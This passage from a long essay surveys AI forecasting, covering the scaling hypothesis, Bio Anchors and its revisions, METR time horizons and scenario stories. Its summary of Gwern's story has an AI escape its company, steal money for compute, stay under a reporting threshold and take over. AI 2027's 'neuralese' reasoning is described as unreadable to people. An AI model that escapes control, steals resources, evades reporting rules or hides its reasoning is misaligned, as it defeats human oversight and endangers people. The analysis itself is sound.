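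He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, a fall of nearly half, and extended the curve to calculate 1.24 for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation. He seems to have mixed units, because the 3.3 uses logarithms to base 2 and the other figures use natural logarithms. On a single scale GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had reduced it by only a quarter. If anything the correction helps his case, because the next step would then be roughly as big as the one that had impressed him. The probability that the model typically gave to the right token rose from about 10% in GPT-2 to 18% in GPT-3, and would reach about 29% in the larger model. He wrote that he did not know what abilities would come with that improvement, and that as far as he knew nobody else did either.

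### The charge against the experts

Gwern was scathing about most AI researchers. He wrote that in 2010 everyone who really believed in deep learning would have fit in a moderately sized conference room. By his account, respected experts spent the middle of the decade explaining why scaling up could not work, gave no numbers that anyone could check, and rarely admitted afterwards that they had been wrong. The roboticist Hans Moravec was one of the few who had done better. He predicted in 1998 that computers cheap enough for ordinary researchers would rival the human brain in the 2020s, and that AI progress would speed up as they arrived.

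The strongest part of this charge is that researchers would have made the same reassuring public statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. If so, their reassurances were not evidence against it. This seems right, but the same applies to enthusiastic statements from a company that sells language models.

Gwern's tone is harsher than his own account of who foresaw what justifies. He knew of nobody, including the believers he praised, who had predicted with numbers that these abilities would appear at this size. He had been sceptical himself when he first became interested in AI in 2004. He also picked out his visionaries after the event, without counting the people who had been just as confident about ideas that failed. Neural networks had been a popular answer in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which does not suggest that the whole field had dismissed them. But choosing that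 answer is very different from believing that bigger networks would be enough.

### Doubts about GPT-3

The blogger nostalgebraist, a careful sceptic, had built a chatbot on GPT-2 and read tens of thousands of samples of its writing. In May 2020, nostalgebraist (2020) called the GPT-3 paper disappointing because GPT-2 had already shown that enlarging a language model produces surprising results, and GPT-3 made the same point with bigger numbers.

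The blogger also doubted that GPT-3 was learning from the examples in its prompts. In the arithmetic tests, Brown and colleagues had given it 50 solved sums. Someone who can add does not need 50 examples, and the fiftieth probably teaches nothing that the first 49 did not. Perhaps the examples only told GPT-3 which of its existing skills to use. Another blogger, janus, later tested this on translation from French and found that GPT-3 often did not attempt a translation when given no examples. Once the prompt made the task clear, extra examples did not help. The LAMBADA result fits this explanation, because the examples helped by showing that the answer should be exactly one word.

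GPT-3 did manage some tasks that look more like real learning. Brown and colleagues made up words, defined each one once, and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. It succeeded all six times, though that is a small sample. Even if janus was right about the examples, GPT-3 must have learned French during pretraining, which is what matters for the claim that pretraining on text leads to general ability.

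In the comments on the 2020 post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that confirming a prediction is worth something, and that GPT-3 had confirmed the GPT-2 paper's prediction that bigger models would have more general abilities. The blogger replied to critics that on many individual tasks improvement had almost stopped by 175 billion parameters, with GPT-3 still well behind fine-tuned models, and expected people would always prefer fine-tuning to prompting.

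A longer essay followed a year later. The enthusiasts' case, as laid out by nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, has four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add computation and text.
2. It could fall all the way to the floor that the randomness of text sets.
3. A model that reached the floor would have most human abilities.
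4. Each affordable increase in size makes models noticeably smarter.

The blogger accepted the first three and doubted the fourth. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller. So either the tests badly underestimated GPT-3 or the extra size had added very little intelligence, and nobody had done the experiments to find out which. Bigger models seemed to write for longer before producing something absurd, but the absurdities were just as bad.

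This led to some testable forecasts. Future models would be very useful but banal, automating the routine language tasks that GPT-3 could almost do. They would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, would remain weak at abstract reasoning, and little would come of them. They might one day be components of a more general system.

In a comment on the essay, janus explained how a smooth fall in loss could still produce sudden jumps in ability. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and any bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will complete the task about 0.003% of the time. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see the model keep failing and then suddenly succeed. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, already included a few such jumps at around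 100 billion parameters when nostalgebraist published the essay, and the blogger added a note conceding this.

### The predictions by late 2026

Gwern's worst forecast in 2020 was that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. He thought that Google and DeepMind lacked the conviction to copy OpenAI. Within two years both were training huge language models and Facebook was releasing one to the public, as he noted in May 2022 in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He also made forecasts there for the next two years, and has since added notes on how some of them turned out.

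| Forecast, May 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Big companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 made them rush to do so, and Gwern calls this his most important mistake |
| Computers will soon generate convincing video, speech and music | Right |
| The largest image models will resist inputs designed to fool them | Not shown by 2025, and researchers had largely abandoned the question |
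| Large models will be able to go on learning after release | Research supported it by 2025, but companies did not use it |
| DeepMind will scale up Gato, a single network for chat, games and robots | Google moved DeepMind on to a rival to ChatGPT, and similar systems began to reappear only recently |

He also expected no major progress on self-driving cars, but Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities by 2025. He suggested that mathematics might be close to a sudden improvement, and later results strongly support this. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems. When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

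Such results are hard to reconcile with the forecast that language models would stay weak at abstract reasoning. In 2020 Gwern also proposed measuring flexible reasoning with something like the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that gives only a few examples of each rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the current version of the test, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.5% of the original kind of puzzle. People also do not now prefer fine-tuning for ordinary jobs. They type a request to a model that its developer has already fine-tuned to follow instructions in general.

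The sceptics were right about some things. In the same exchange with janus, nostalgebraist described reasoning as a game between a "babbler" that produces ideas and a "critic" that rejects most of them, and suspected that a language model would work better inside some larger procedure than alone. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and tools for running code now serve roughly as the critic. The systems that solve research mathematics are therefore not simply bigger versions of GPT-3, which makes it hard to say who won the argument over step four.

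The evidence mostly supports the strong scaling hypothesis. Simple, general methods kept improving as developers spent more, which was Gwern's central claim, and reinforcement learning also benefited from scale. But developers also had to work out what to scale, and parameter count, which had made GPT-3 famous, became much less important after 2022.

The weak hypothesis has hardly been tested over the same period, because its main sponsor switched to language models. Gwern noticed something similar in 2022 about training networks on recordings of brain activity. He was optimistic about the idea in the long run, but thought ordinary methods were working so well that they left little room for it.

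## Bio Anchors and the compute-based timeline models

Forecasters who accept the strong scaling hypothesis can estimate how much computation advanced AI needs and when a developer will be able to pay for it. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She started it three months after the release of GPT-2 and posted it in September 2020, four months after the GPT-3 paper. In an accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked readers not to share the main charts on social media because many of the numbers were still rough. The forecast mattered to many people because Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), probably most of the money in AI safety.

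### One large model

Cotra wanted to forecast transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she said this would mean the economy growing about ten times as fast as it does now, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her definition doesn't specify what the AI looks like, partly because she wanted to avoid arguments about that.

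Transformative AI (TAI) is too open-ended to price, so in Bio Anchors Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model, something like GPT-3, that would transform the economy once people ran many copies of it. She did not claim that TAI would definitely come about this way. Programmers might get there sooner with hand-written code or a collection of specialised models, and a shortage of data could delay it. But she had chosen to model a single very large trained network before she put in any numbers.

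### How much computation

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation is enough for human-level intelligence. She relied on her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how powerful a computer would have to be to match the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. Carlsmith's central estimate was that one firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, which gives a total of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the upper end. Neurons may do complicated things internally, but there are a thousand times fewer of them than synapses, so he thought they probably did not change the total much.

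Engineers tend to do worse than evolution at first. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and see less, though they keep improving. Cotra therefore guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need to be ten times the size of the brain, using 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thought.

The cost of training such a model depends on how long it has to act before it finds out whether it did well. Cotra called this the "effective horizon length". A language model gets feedback on every word, so its horizon is about a second. A program learning the video game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it learns whether it won, and an animal needs years to find out whether it will reproduce. The training cost is then roughly

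FLOP per second of thought × seconds per data point × number of data points.

A commenter who later reviewed Cotra's figures put the median number of data points at 22 trillion. With a horizon of 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, the calculation is 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra's median for horizons of about that length is a few times higher. She worked with wide ranges, so multiplying single values only approximates her result.

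She was unsure which horizon was right, so she made three separate estimates. She added three more that did not start from ordinary neural networks:

- For the lifetime anchor, she counted the computation a brain does while growing up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised this a great deal, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency.
- For the evolution anchor, she counted the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. She assumed about 10²¹ of them alive at any time, each with roughly the brainpower of a nematode worm.
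- For the genome anchor, she imagined a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. A developer would search for a good learning algorithm of that size, much more efficiently than evolution did.

These are the medians and weights that Epoch AI gave in a 2022 summary of the report:

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
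| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra held back the remaining 10% in case all six figures were much too low.

The weights are judgments, and she told Filan that nearly all the criticism she received was about them. She gave the lifetime anchor so little weight because machines had always taken longer than people to learn a task. She also argued that if a million dollars were enough to train a transformative model, somebody would already have done it. GPT-3 is evidence for her view, because OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train it, roughly a third of the unadjusted lifetime figure, and it was not considered a third of the way to the abilities of an educated adult.

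### When somebody can pay

Cotra then projected that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She expected spending on the largest training run to climb quickly until 2025, then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

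"Effective compute" is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. After 2025, Cotra's three trends together raise it about 2.5-fold a year (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32).

Her model gives TAI about an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year is 2052 in Epoch AI's summary and 2053 in her interview with Filan, and she rounded it to 2050.

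Cotra trusted the algorithmic trend least. It came mainly from a 2020 study of image classifiers, whose researchers retrained six systems dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can aim directly at a fixed image test, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

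### The other routes in the sum

Some of the anchors resemble routes to advanced AI other than language models. The lifetime anchor estimates the compute needed to train a machine that learns as efficiently as a child, which is roughly the goal of research on brain-inspired learners. The evolution anchor estimates the compute needed for something like Clune's outer program that searches for good learning systems, or the simulated evolution that Bostrom considered in 2014. Anchors that assume long horizons suit reinforcement learners with rare rewards, while those that assume short horizons suit language models.

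But Cotra used biology only to estimate how much computation training would take. Under every anchor, a developer gets TAI by paying for one enormous training run, so the model leaves out routes whose main obstacle is something other than compute. Whole brain emulation mostly needs better microscopes and neuroscience, and a copied adult brain would not need a training run because it has already learned. Embryo selection needs twenty years for the children to grow up.

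Epoch AI later listed Bio Anchors with other timeline models, including a separate emulation model with a median of 2064. The list shows a 25% chance for emulation by 2050 and 88% by 2100, compared with Cotra's 78% by 2100. Bio Anchors has 0.50 and emulation has 0.03 in what seems to be the column of weights for combining the forecasts.

Cotra's model accounts for new ideas only through changes in the compute needed for TAI. Ordinary algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed. She represented breakthroughs by lowering the chance that all the anchors are too low from 10% to 3% by 2100. When she kept it at 10% during the interview, the chance of TAI by 2100 dropped from nearly 80% to about 70%. Removing ordinary algorithmic progress had a bigger effect, cutting the 2100 figure to 60% and the 2036 figure from about 20% to 12%.

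She described another way to model a breakthrough, which she had not used. For example, one could assume a 5% chance that anybody knew in 2020 how to make a machine learn like a child, rising to 50% by 2080. By 2080 the computation would have been affordable for decades, so TAI would be about as likely as the discovery. She left this out because she would have had to make up the percentages and did not think breakthroughs were an important part of the story.

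Cotra's method allows for other routes to TAI. She was estimating an amount of computation that ought to be enough without anybody learning anything new. If someone finds a method that needs less, she argues, TAI will come sooner, and her date is still a reasonable upper limit. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in similar terms in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. In a longer summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he mentioned hand-written programs, systems trained to learn more efficiently and combinations of many specialised systems as reasons the estimated date might be too late.

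That is a fair defence if scaling eventually works. If it doesn't, the model includes no other route to TAI. Cotra told Filan that somebody who gave her premise only a 10% chance would get at most a 10% chance of TAI this century. But a person could reasonably think that scaled-up networks will never be enough and that a brain-inspired design will succeed in 2060. The model can't represent that view, so for such a person it does exclude the other routes.

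Karnofsky argued that even if human brains reason in some unique way, anyone who could rerun the whole history of natural selection should find it again. This evolution anchor gives about a 50% chance of TAI by 2100. Its weakness is that evolution also needs an environment, and Cotra counted only the computation in animals' nervous systems. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate that environment but made little headway. They instead used the sunlight that reaches the Earth to set an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP on the nervous systems' computation. This is a fifth of Cotra's figure, a difference that barely matters because the anchor has a weight of 10%.

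The model also encouraged people to think about fewer routes to TAI by making it look close. Cotra told Filan that if TAI might be only 10 or 20 years away, Open Philanthropy had a good chance of knowing which institutions would build it, and even which architectures they would use. If it was at least 40 years away, she would have favoured slower and broader work, such as supporting high school students. This is reasonable, because a planner who expects TAI in ten years has much less need to consider a technique that is thirty years from working. But the argument depends on a date that came from a model that included only one kind of machine.

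### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he imagined a debate with Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose 1998 forecast Gwern praised. In a 1988 book, Moravec had predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach his estimate of the brain's power, 10¹³ operations per second. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

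Yudkowsky argued that the arrival date of advanced AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of available computing power, but they know very little about the other two factors, and a mistake about either is enough to make the predicted date wrong.

He was confident that a designer who understood intelligence could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can do only about 100 steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognise something, and it compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can do a billion sequential steps in the same time. It can also imitate parallel work by doing the pieces one after another, whereas a slow parallel machine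 cannot always imitate fast sequential work. He also put the brain's energy use at about half a million times the physical minimum. If he is right, the brain's FLOP count is a poor guide to how much computation a machine needs.

He also expected researchers to find a method so different that Cotra's calculation would no longer apply. If scaling would not produce advanced AI until the 2050s, they would have three decades to look for something better and would probably find it. So he expected advanced AI sooner than she did.

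In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky responded that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions the report explicitly did not make about how people would develop TAI. Yudkowsky had anticipated a response like this, and thought that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations would make readers trust its number more, however many caveats it included.

Both sides agreed that a better method would bring transformative AI sooner, but they disagreed about whether a forecast that leaves out such methods is useful. Cotra's upper limit holds up fairly well against this objection. Her median does not, because it is a good forecast only if nobody finds a better method first.

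Steven Byrnes has since made a similar argument about one route. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he claims that intelligence has a fairly simple core which nobody has discovered yet, and he offers the human brain as evidence. He expects AI built on this core to need "frighteningly little training compute". A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps the computation in a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 at the time and would cost about $30,000 five years later. The commenter thought these figures put most of the lifetime anchor's probability in the following ten years. Extending trends in computation does not help predict when Byrnes's route would produce advanced AI, because developers can already afford the computation but lack the idea.

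### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra had imagined transformative AI as a model able to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including science. By 2022 she thought AI able to do most of the work of machine learning research would be enough, because it would speed up the development of everything else. If people alone would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI made the field ten times faster, they would need only one year.

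She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. With the price halving every two and a half years, that error equals about eight years of price declines. Scaling had continued to yield gains, but this raised her confidence only modestly, because her model already gave an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would eventually work.

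Another change did more to narrow Bio Anchors, which had started as a forecast about large neural networks of any sort, towards networks pretrained on text. The short-horizon anchor of 2020 assumed that a model would think for about 32 seconds on average before getting feedback, much longer than a language model does. In 2022 Cotra put significant weight on a new anchor, "GPT-N", in which a developer scales up a language model to about the size of a brain and trains it further with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. Companies later followed almost exactly this route.

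She had some evidence for this, since language models were improving faster than forecasters had expected. But the supply of text limits how much a model can train on, and a FLOP count does not include that limit. One commenter compared the 22 trillion data points in Cotra's median with an estimate of about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text, and suggested audio, video and training on human feedback as further sources. Another replied that developers would probably soon find ways to train models to learn more from the same amount of data.

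In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of Bio Anchors that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. The update moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2022 Cotra had credited him with working out how research investment drives progress, where she had previously used simple trend lines.

### What went wrong

By February 2026, even 2043 looked late to most people who followed the subject. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander looked for the mistake. He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's model, in which Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data on what had happened.

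Alexander concluded that Cotra and Davidson had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in prices quite well and had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They had expected about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's figure was about 200%. In total they had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 that Cotra's trends give after 2025, perhaps because she expected much faster growth in spending before then.)

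A model that needs a trillion times the computation of GPT-3, or about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, would fall between the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. The wait for that much computation, in years, is 12 orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 3.6-fold growth, the wait is about 22 years (12 / 0.556), and at 10.7-fold growth it is about 12 years (12 / 1.029).

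The mistake about algorithmic progress accounts for most of the difference. Correcting only that would reduce the 22 years to about 13, while correcting only the growth in computation would reduce them to about 18. Even without lowering the image-classifier figure, Cotra would have estimated algorithmic progress at only about 70% a year. Alexander explains that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, than at the frontier, where there is more left to improve.

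The same arithmetic gives a date for each anchor, starting from GPT-3 in 2020 and assuming that growth never slows:

| Anchor | Reached at 3.6-fold growth | Reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2051 | 2037 |

Cotra's dates are later because she expected growth to slow and eventually stop. At the faster rate, the dates for every anchor except the lifetime anchor fall within about nine years of each other, so the choice of anchor matters much less than it did in 2020. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, he got 2030. At the faster rate, the lifetime anchor's date has already passed without producing TAI. This counts against the idea that today's methods learn as efficiently as children, but it isn't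 evidence about whether somebody could invent a method that does.

Alexander also thought that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. He found two major changes in the field's history. Training runs began growing much faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew. In 2024 developers began letting models reason at length before answering, which he considered too small a change to count. He did credit Yudkowsky with the broader argument that advanced AI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody found a better method. By 2026 deep learning seemed to be succeeding.

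A LessWrong post soon afterwards disputed this, arguing that long reasoning was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because developers could now improve results by using more computation each time they ran a model. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each increased it about a hundredfold. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace bigger training runs for long.

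Which of them is right depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander is right that no new route had appeared, since the reasoning models are still language models pretrained on text. But he measured new ideas by how much computation they save, and that figure can include almost any improvement to a language model, even one that changes how the models work. It is therefore hard to say what a paradigm shift would have looked like in his data, short of another kind of system overtaking language models.

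His explanation also supports Yudkowsky's argument more than he seems to acknowledge. Yudkowsky had warned that forecasters could extrapolate computing power but not knowledge, and the forecast failed because Cotra underestimated how quickly knowledge would improve.

The rejoinder also attacked the use of averages. A rough estimate with five inputs can come out surprisingly well if each input is off by a factor of two, since some of the errors cancel, but it is useless if one input is off by a factor of a million. The rejoinder took the evolution anchor, which depends almost entirely on nematodes, as a sign that Cotra's way of choosing anchors was no longer connected to the question. Alexander replies to this sort of criticism that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that a forecast from the medium-horizon anchor alone would be nearly the same. That is true, but it means the spread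 of anchors gave little protection against a mistake that affected all of them. All six used the same growth in spending and similar guesses about algorithms, and the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones most forecasters now expect.

People who think that language models will never be enough often conclude that advanced AI must be far away. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander asked how big a new paradigm they think is needed, and listed the main steps that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024. He argued that if the missing step is about as big as the recent ones, it may be only a few years away. But he chose these steps because they led to language models, so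 they are a better guide to how fast language models improve than to how soon a different approach might overtake them.

### From brains to measured trends

Recent forecasters mostly no longer base their estimates on the brain. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, kept Cotra's effective compute and Davidson's idea that AI speeds up AI research, but dropped the biological anchors. The group relies heavily on measurements by METR, an organisation that gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each would take a skilled person. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.

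The forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 estimated when AI would write software better than a leading company's best engineers, and one of its two methods was to extend METR's trend. The same group published a larger model that December and has updated it in 2026. This model links effective compute to METR's measurements and then includes the speedup from automated coding and research. Alexander reports that the group guessed AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to start seriously improving itself. In early 2026, by his account, the best systems were approaching one day. Going from a day to a working month is about a twentyfold increase, or a little over four doublings, which would take two and a half years at seven months per doubling and less than a year and a half at four months.

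Cotra's horizon is the time a model spends acting before it gets feedback in training, while METR's is the length of task it can do afterwards. Alexander treats them as nearly the same thing. He thinks the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and still isn't transformative. But as Karnofsky pointed out, a model that learns to write one good sentence at a time might be able to write a whole essay. If systems that learned mostly by predicting the next word can do a day's work, this is evidence for the short-horizon anchor. Cotra had told Filan that she would give that anchor more weight if models learned long tasks with less compute than expected. The evidence is not very strong, since developers now also train models on long tasks with reinforcement learning.

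Forecasts that extend METR's trend are tied more closely to language models than Cotra's 2020 forecast was. Someone could have applied her calculation to a network that learned from video or in simulated worlds, with different guesses about the data. But the agents in METR's trend are all language models, so anyone who extends it is assuming text pretraining, whether or not they mention it. The resulting dates are probably better, because forecasters are measuring the systems that people are actually building. They apply only to those systems, though, and METR's trend would not show whether a team working on Byrnes's kind of AI was succeeding.

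## AI 2027 and the narrative scenarios before and after it

Timeline models estimate when advanced AI will arrive but describe little of the years before it. Since 2021, several writers have tried to describe those years in stories that start from the present, often go year by year, and include numbers. *AI 2027* is the best known. Its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a shorter story of the same kind four years earlier.

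### Writing the future forwards

In *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, kokotajlod (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year up to 2026 as if the earlier ones had happened as described. He thought most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged that way. He also complained that people discussed the future of AI too abstractly, arguing about fast and slow transitions without describing any particular year. He found it hard to write in that much detail, and sometimes kept an implausible event because he could think of nothing better. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly, and said future critics should compare it with one they had written themselves in 2021.

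He began with GPT-3, which was then just over a year old. In the story, companies train larger models on pictures as well as text, chatbots become popular, and programmers link many model calls together into what he called "bureaucracies". By 2026 developers have improved the language models by combining their general knowledge with reinforcement learning techniques from game-playing agents, and useful AI assistants arrive.

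Much of this proved accurate. Kokotajlo described models writing notes to themselves as they worked, which developers later called chain of thought. He guessed that the largest training run of 2024 would use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matched Epoch AI's central estimate in June 2024. Clara Collier, who interviewed him about the predictions in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), called them "frighteningly accurate".

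Some of Kokotajlo's predictions were also wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, lists three mistakes. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to match people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected AI-written propaganda to matter more than it did. Kokotajlo has also admitted that he expected the public models of December 2022 to be better than they were.

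The Diplomacy mistake is the most interesting one here because it involved a different technique. In Kokotajlo's story, large general models reach expert level after years of tinkering. Meta reached that level about three years before the date in the story with Cicero, a system built for the game that combined several small models, some of them pretrained on text. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in the autumn of 2022 and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. But it could only play Diplomacy, and it might have done worse against experts who knew they were facing a machine.

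### A takeover that starts with evolution

Gwern's 2022 short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, describes an AI that escapes from a technology company and destroys humanity within weeks. Gwern wanted to show that this could happen with only the kinds of neural network and scaling effects that researchers already knew about, but he did not start from a language model.

Gwern's AI, HQU, comes out of an evolutionary search. A program starts from basic chip operations such as matrix multiplication, generates random code, runs it in a large family of simulated games, and keeps whatever earns more reward. Over many generations, the search reinvents layered networks and the methods for training them. This closely resembles the outer program Clune proposed in 2019. Predicting text is one of many tasks HQU takes on later, along with web browsing, programming and hidden-information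 games. He mentions GPT-3 as one of the small specialist models that such a system replaces.

HQU would still be a capable learner without any text, so it fails the test for a language-model route. Text matters more to the plot, in which HQU reads a web page about an imaginary AI called Clippy that turns on its makers to produce paperclips, and notices that its own situation looks similar. It works out that acting like Clippy would earn enormous reward, breaks out through a badly written website, steals money to rent computers, and eventually trains a much larger successor using scaling methods it discovered itself.

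The story takes place in "20XX", and its chapters cover a second, a minute, an hour, a day and then a week. Gwern could leave out the date because he was describing how fast a takeover might go once it began. In the story, researchers must report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, about 14 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3, and HQU's run stays below that threshold.

One critic on the Alignment Forum asked why simpler models in the same world had not already caused a catastrophe. If a company has enough computation to evolve huge numbers of networks, it could surely have used that computation to train one ordinary network and got something very powerful years earlier. In 2022, Gwern similarly thought that the older research on automated network design would have made better use of its computation by simply enlarging a standard model. Anyone who writes about another route has to deal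 with this objection, which has become harder to answer since GPT-3.

### Straight lines from GPT-4

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a long essay that contains a story and starts from GPT-4. He estimated that developers were increasing computation by half an order of magnitude a year and improving algorithms at about the same rate, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. He added gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes, such as longer reasoning and access to tools, that let a model use abilities it already has. On these trends he thought it strikingly plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies would then run millions of copies and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

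Aschenbrenner considered ways this might fail. For example, developers might run out of text. He expected them to find ways to train models on less, but widened his error bars because he was unsure. He also pointed out that spending and chip design could not keep advancing at this pace for long after 2030, so advanced AI would probably arrive within the decade or take much longer. He therefore treated the failure of language models mainly as a long delay, and did not write a story about what might replace them.

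### How Agent-1 leads to Agent-5

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues returned to the year-by-year method. They wrote each period in turn until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over 100 people. They said they aimed to be accurate and described the result as roughly their best guess.

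AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its plot depends on text pretraining from the start. OpenBrain pretrains its models on about one internet's worth of text, trains them to follow instructions, and then trains them on coding and web tasks. Its new data centres can supply 10²⁸ FLOP for a single model, about 500 times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP needed for GPT-4.

OpenBrain then concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, the company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would have in a week and a half without AI. They estimate that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the other half from more computation. A multiplier of 10 would therefore make overall progress (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times as fast, which they round to 5.

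| Date in the story | System | What is new | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code well under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Learns continuously, with new weights every day | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Reasons without words and learns from its own best work | 4, then 10 by June |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Learns from much less data and computation | 50 |
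| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Consists partly of readable code | Not given |

In *AI 2027*, thousands of copies of Agent-2 make the two discoveries behind Agent-3, one of which is "neuralese". A present-day model reasons by writing tokens and reading them back, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries only log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. Inside the network, each layer passes thousands of numbers to the next. If the model could feed those numbers back to itself, each step of its reasoning might carry over 1,000 times more information, but people could no longer read its reasoning. Alexander wondered in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* whether people think in something similar.

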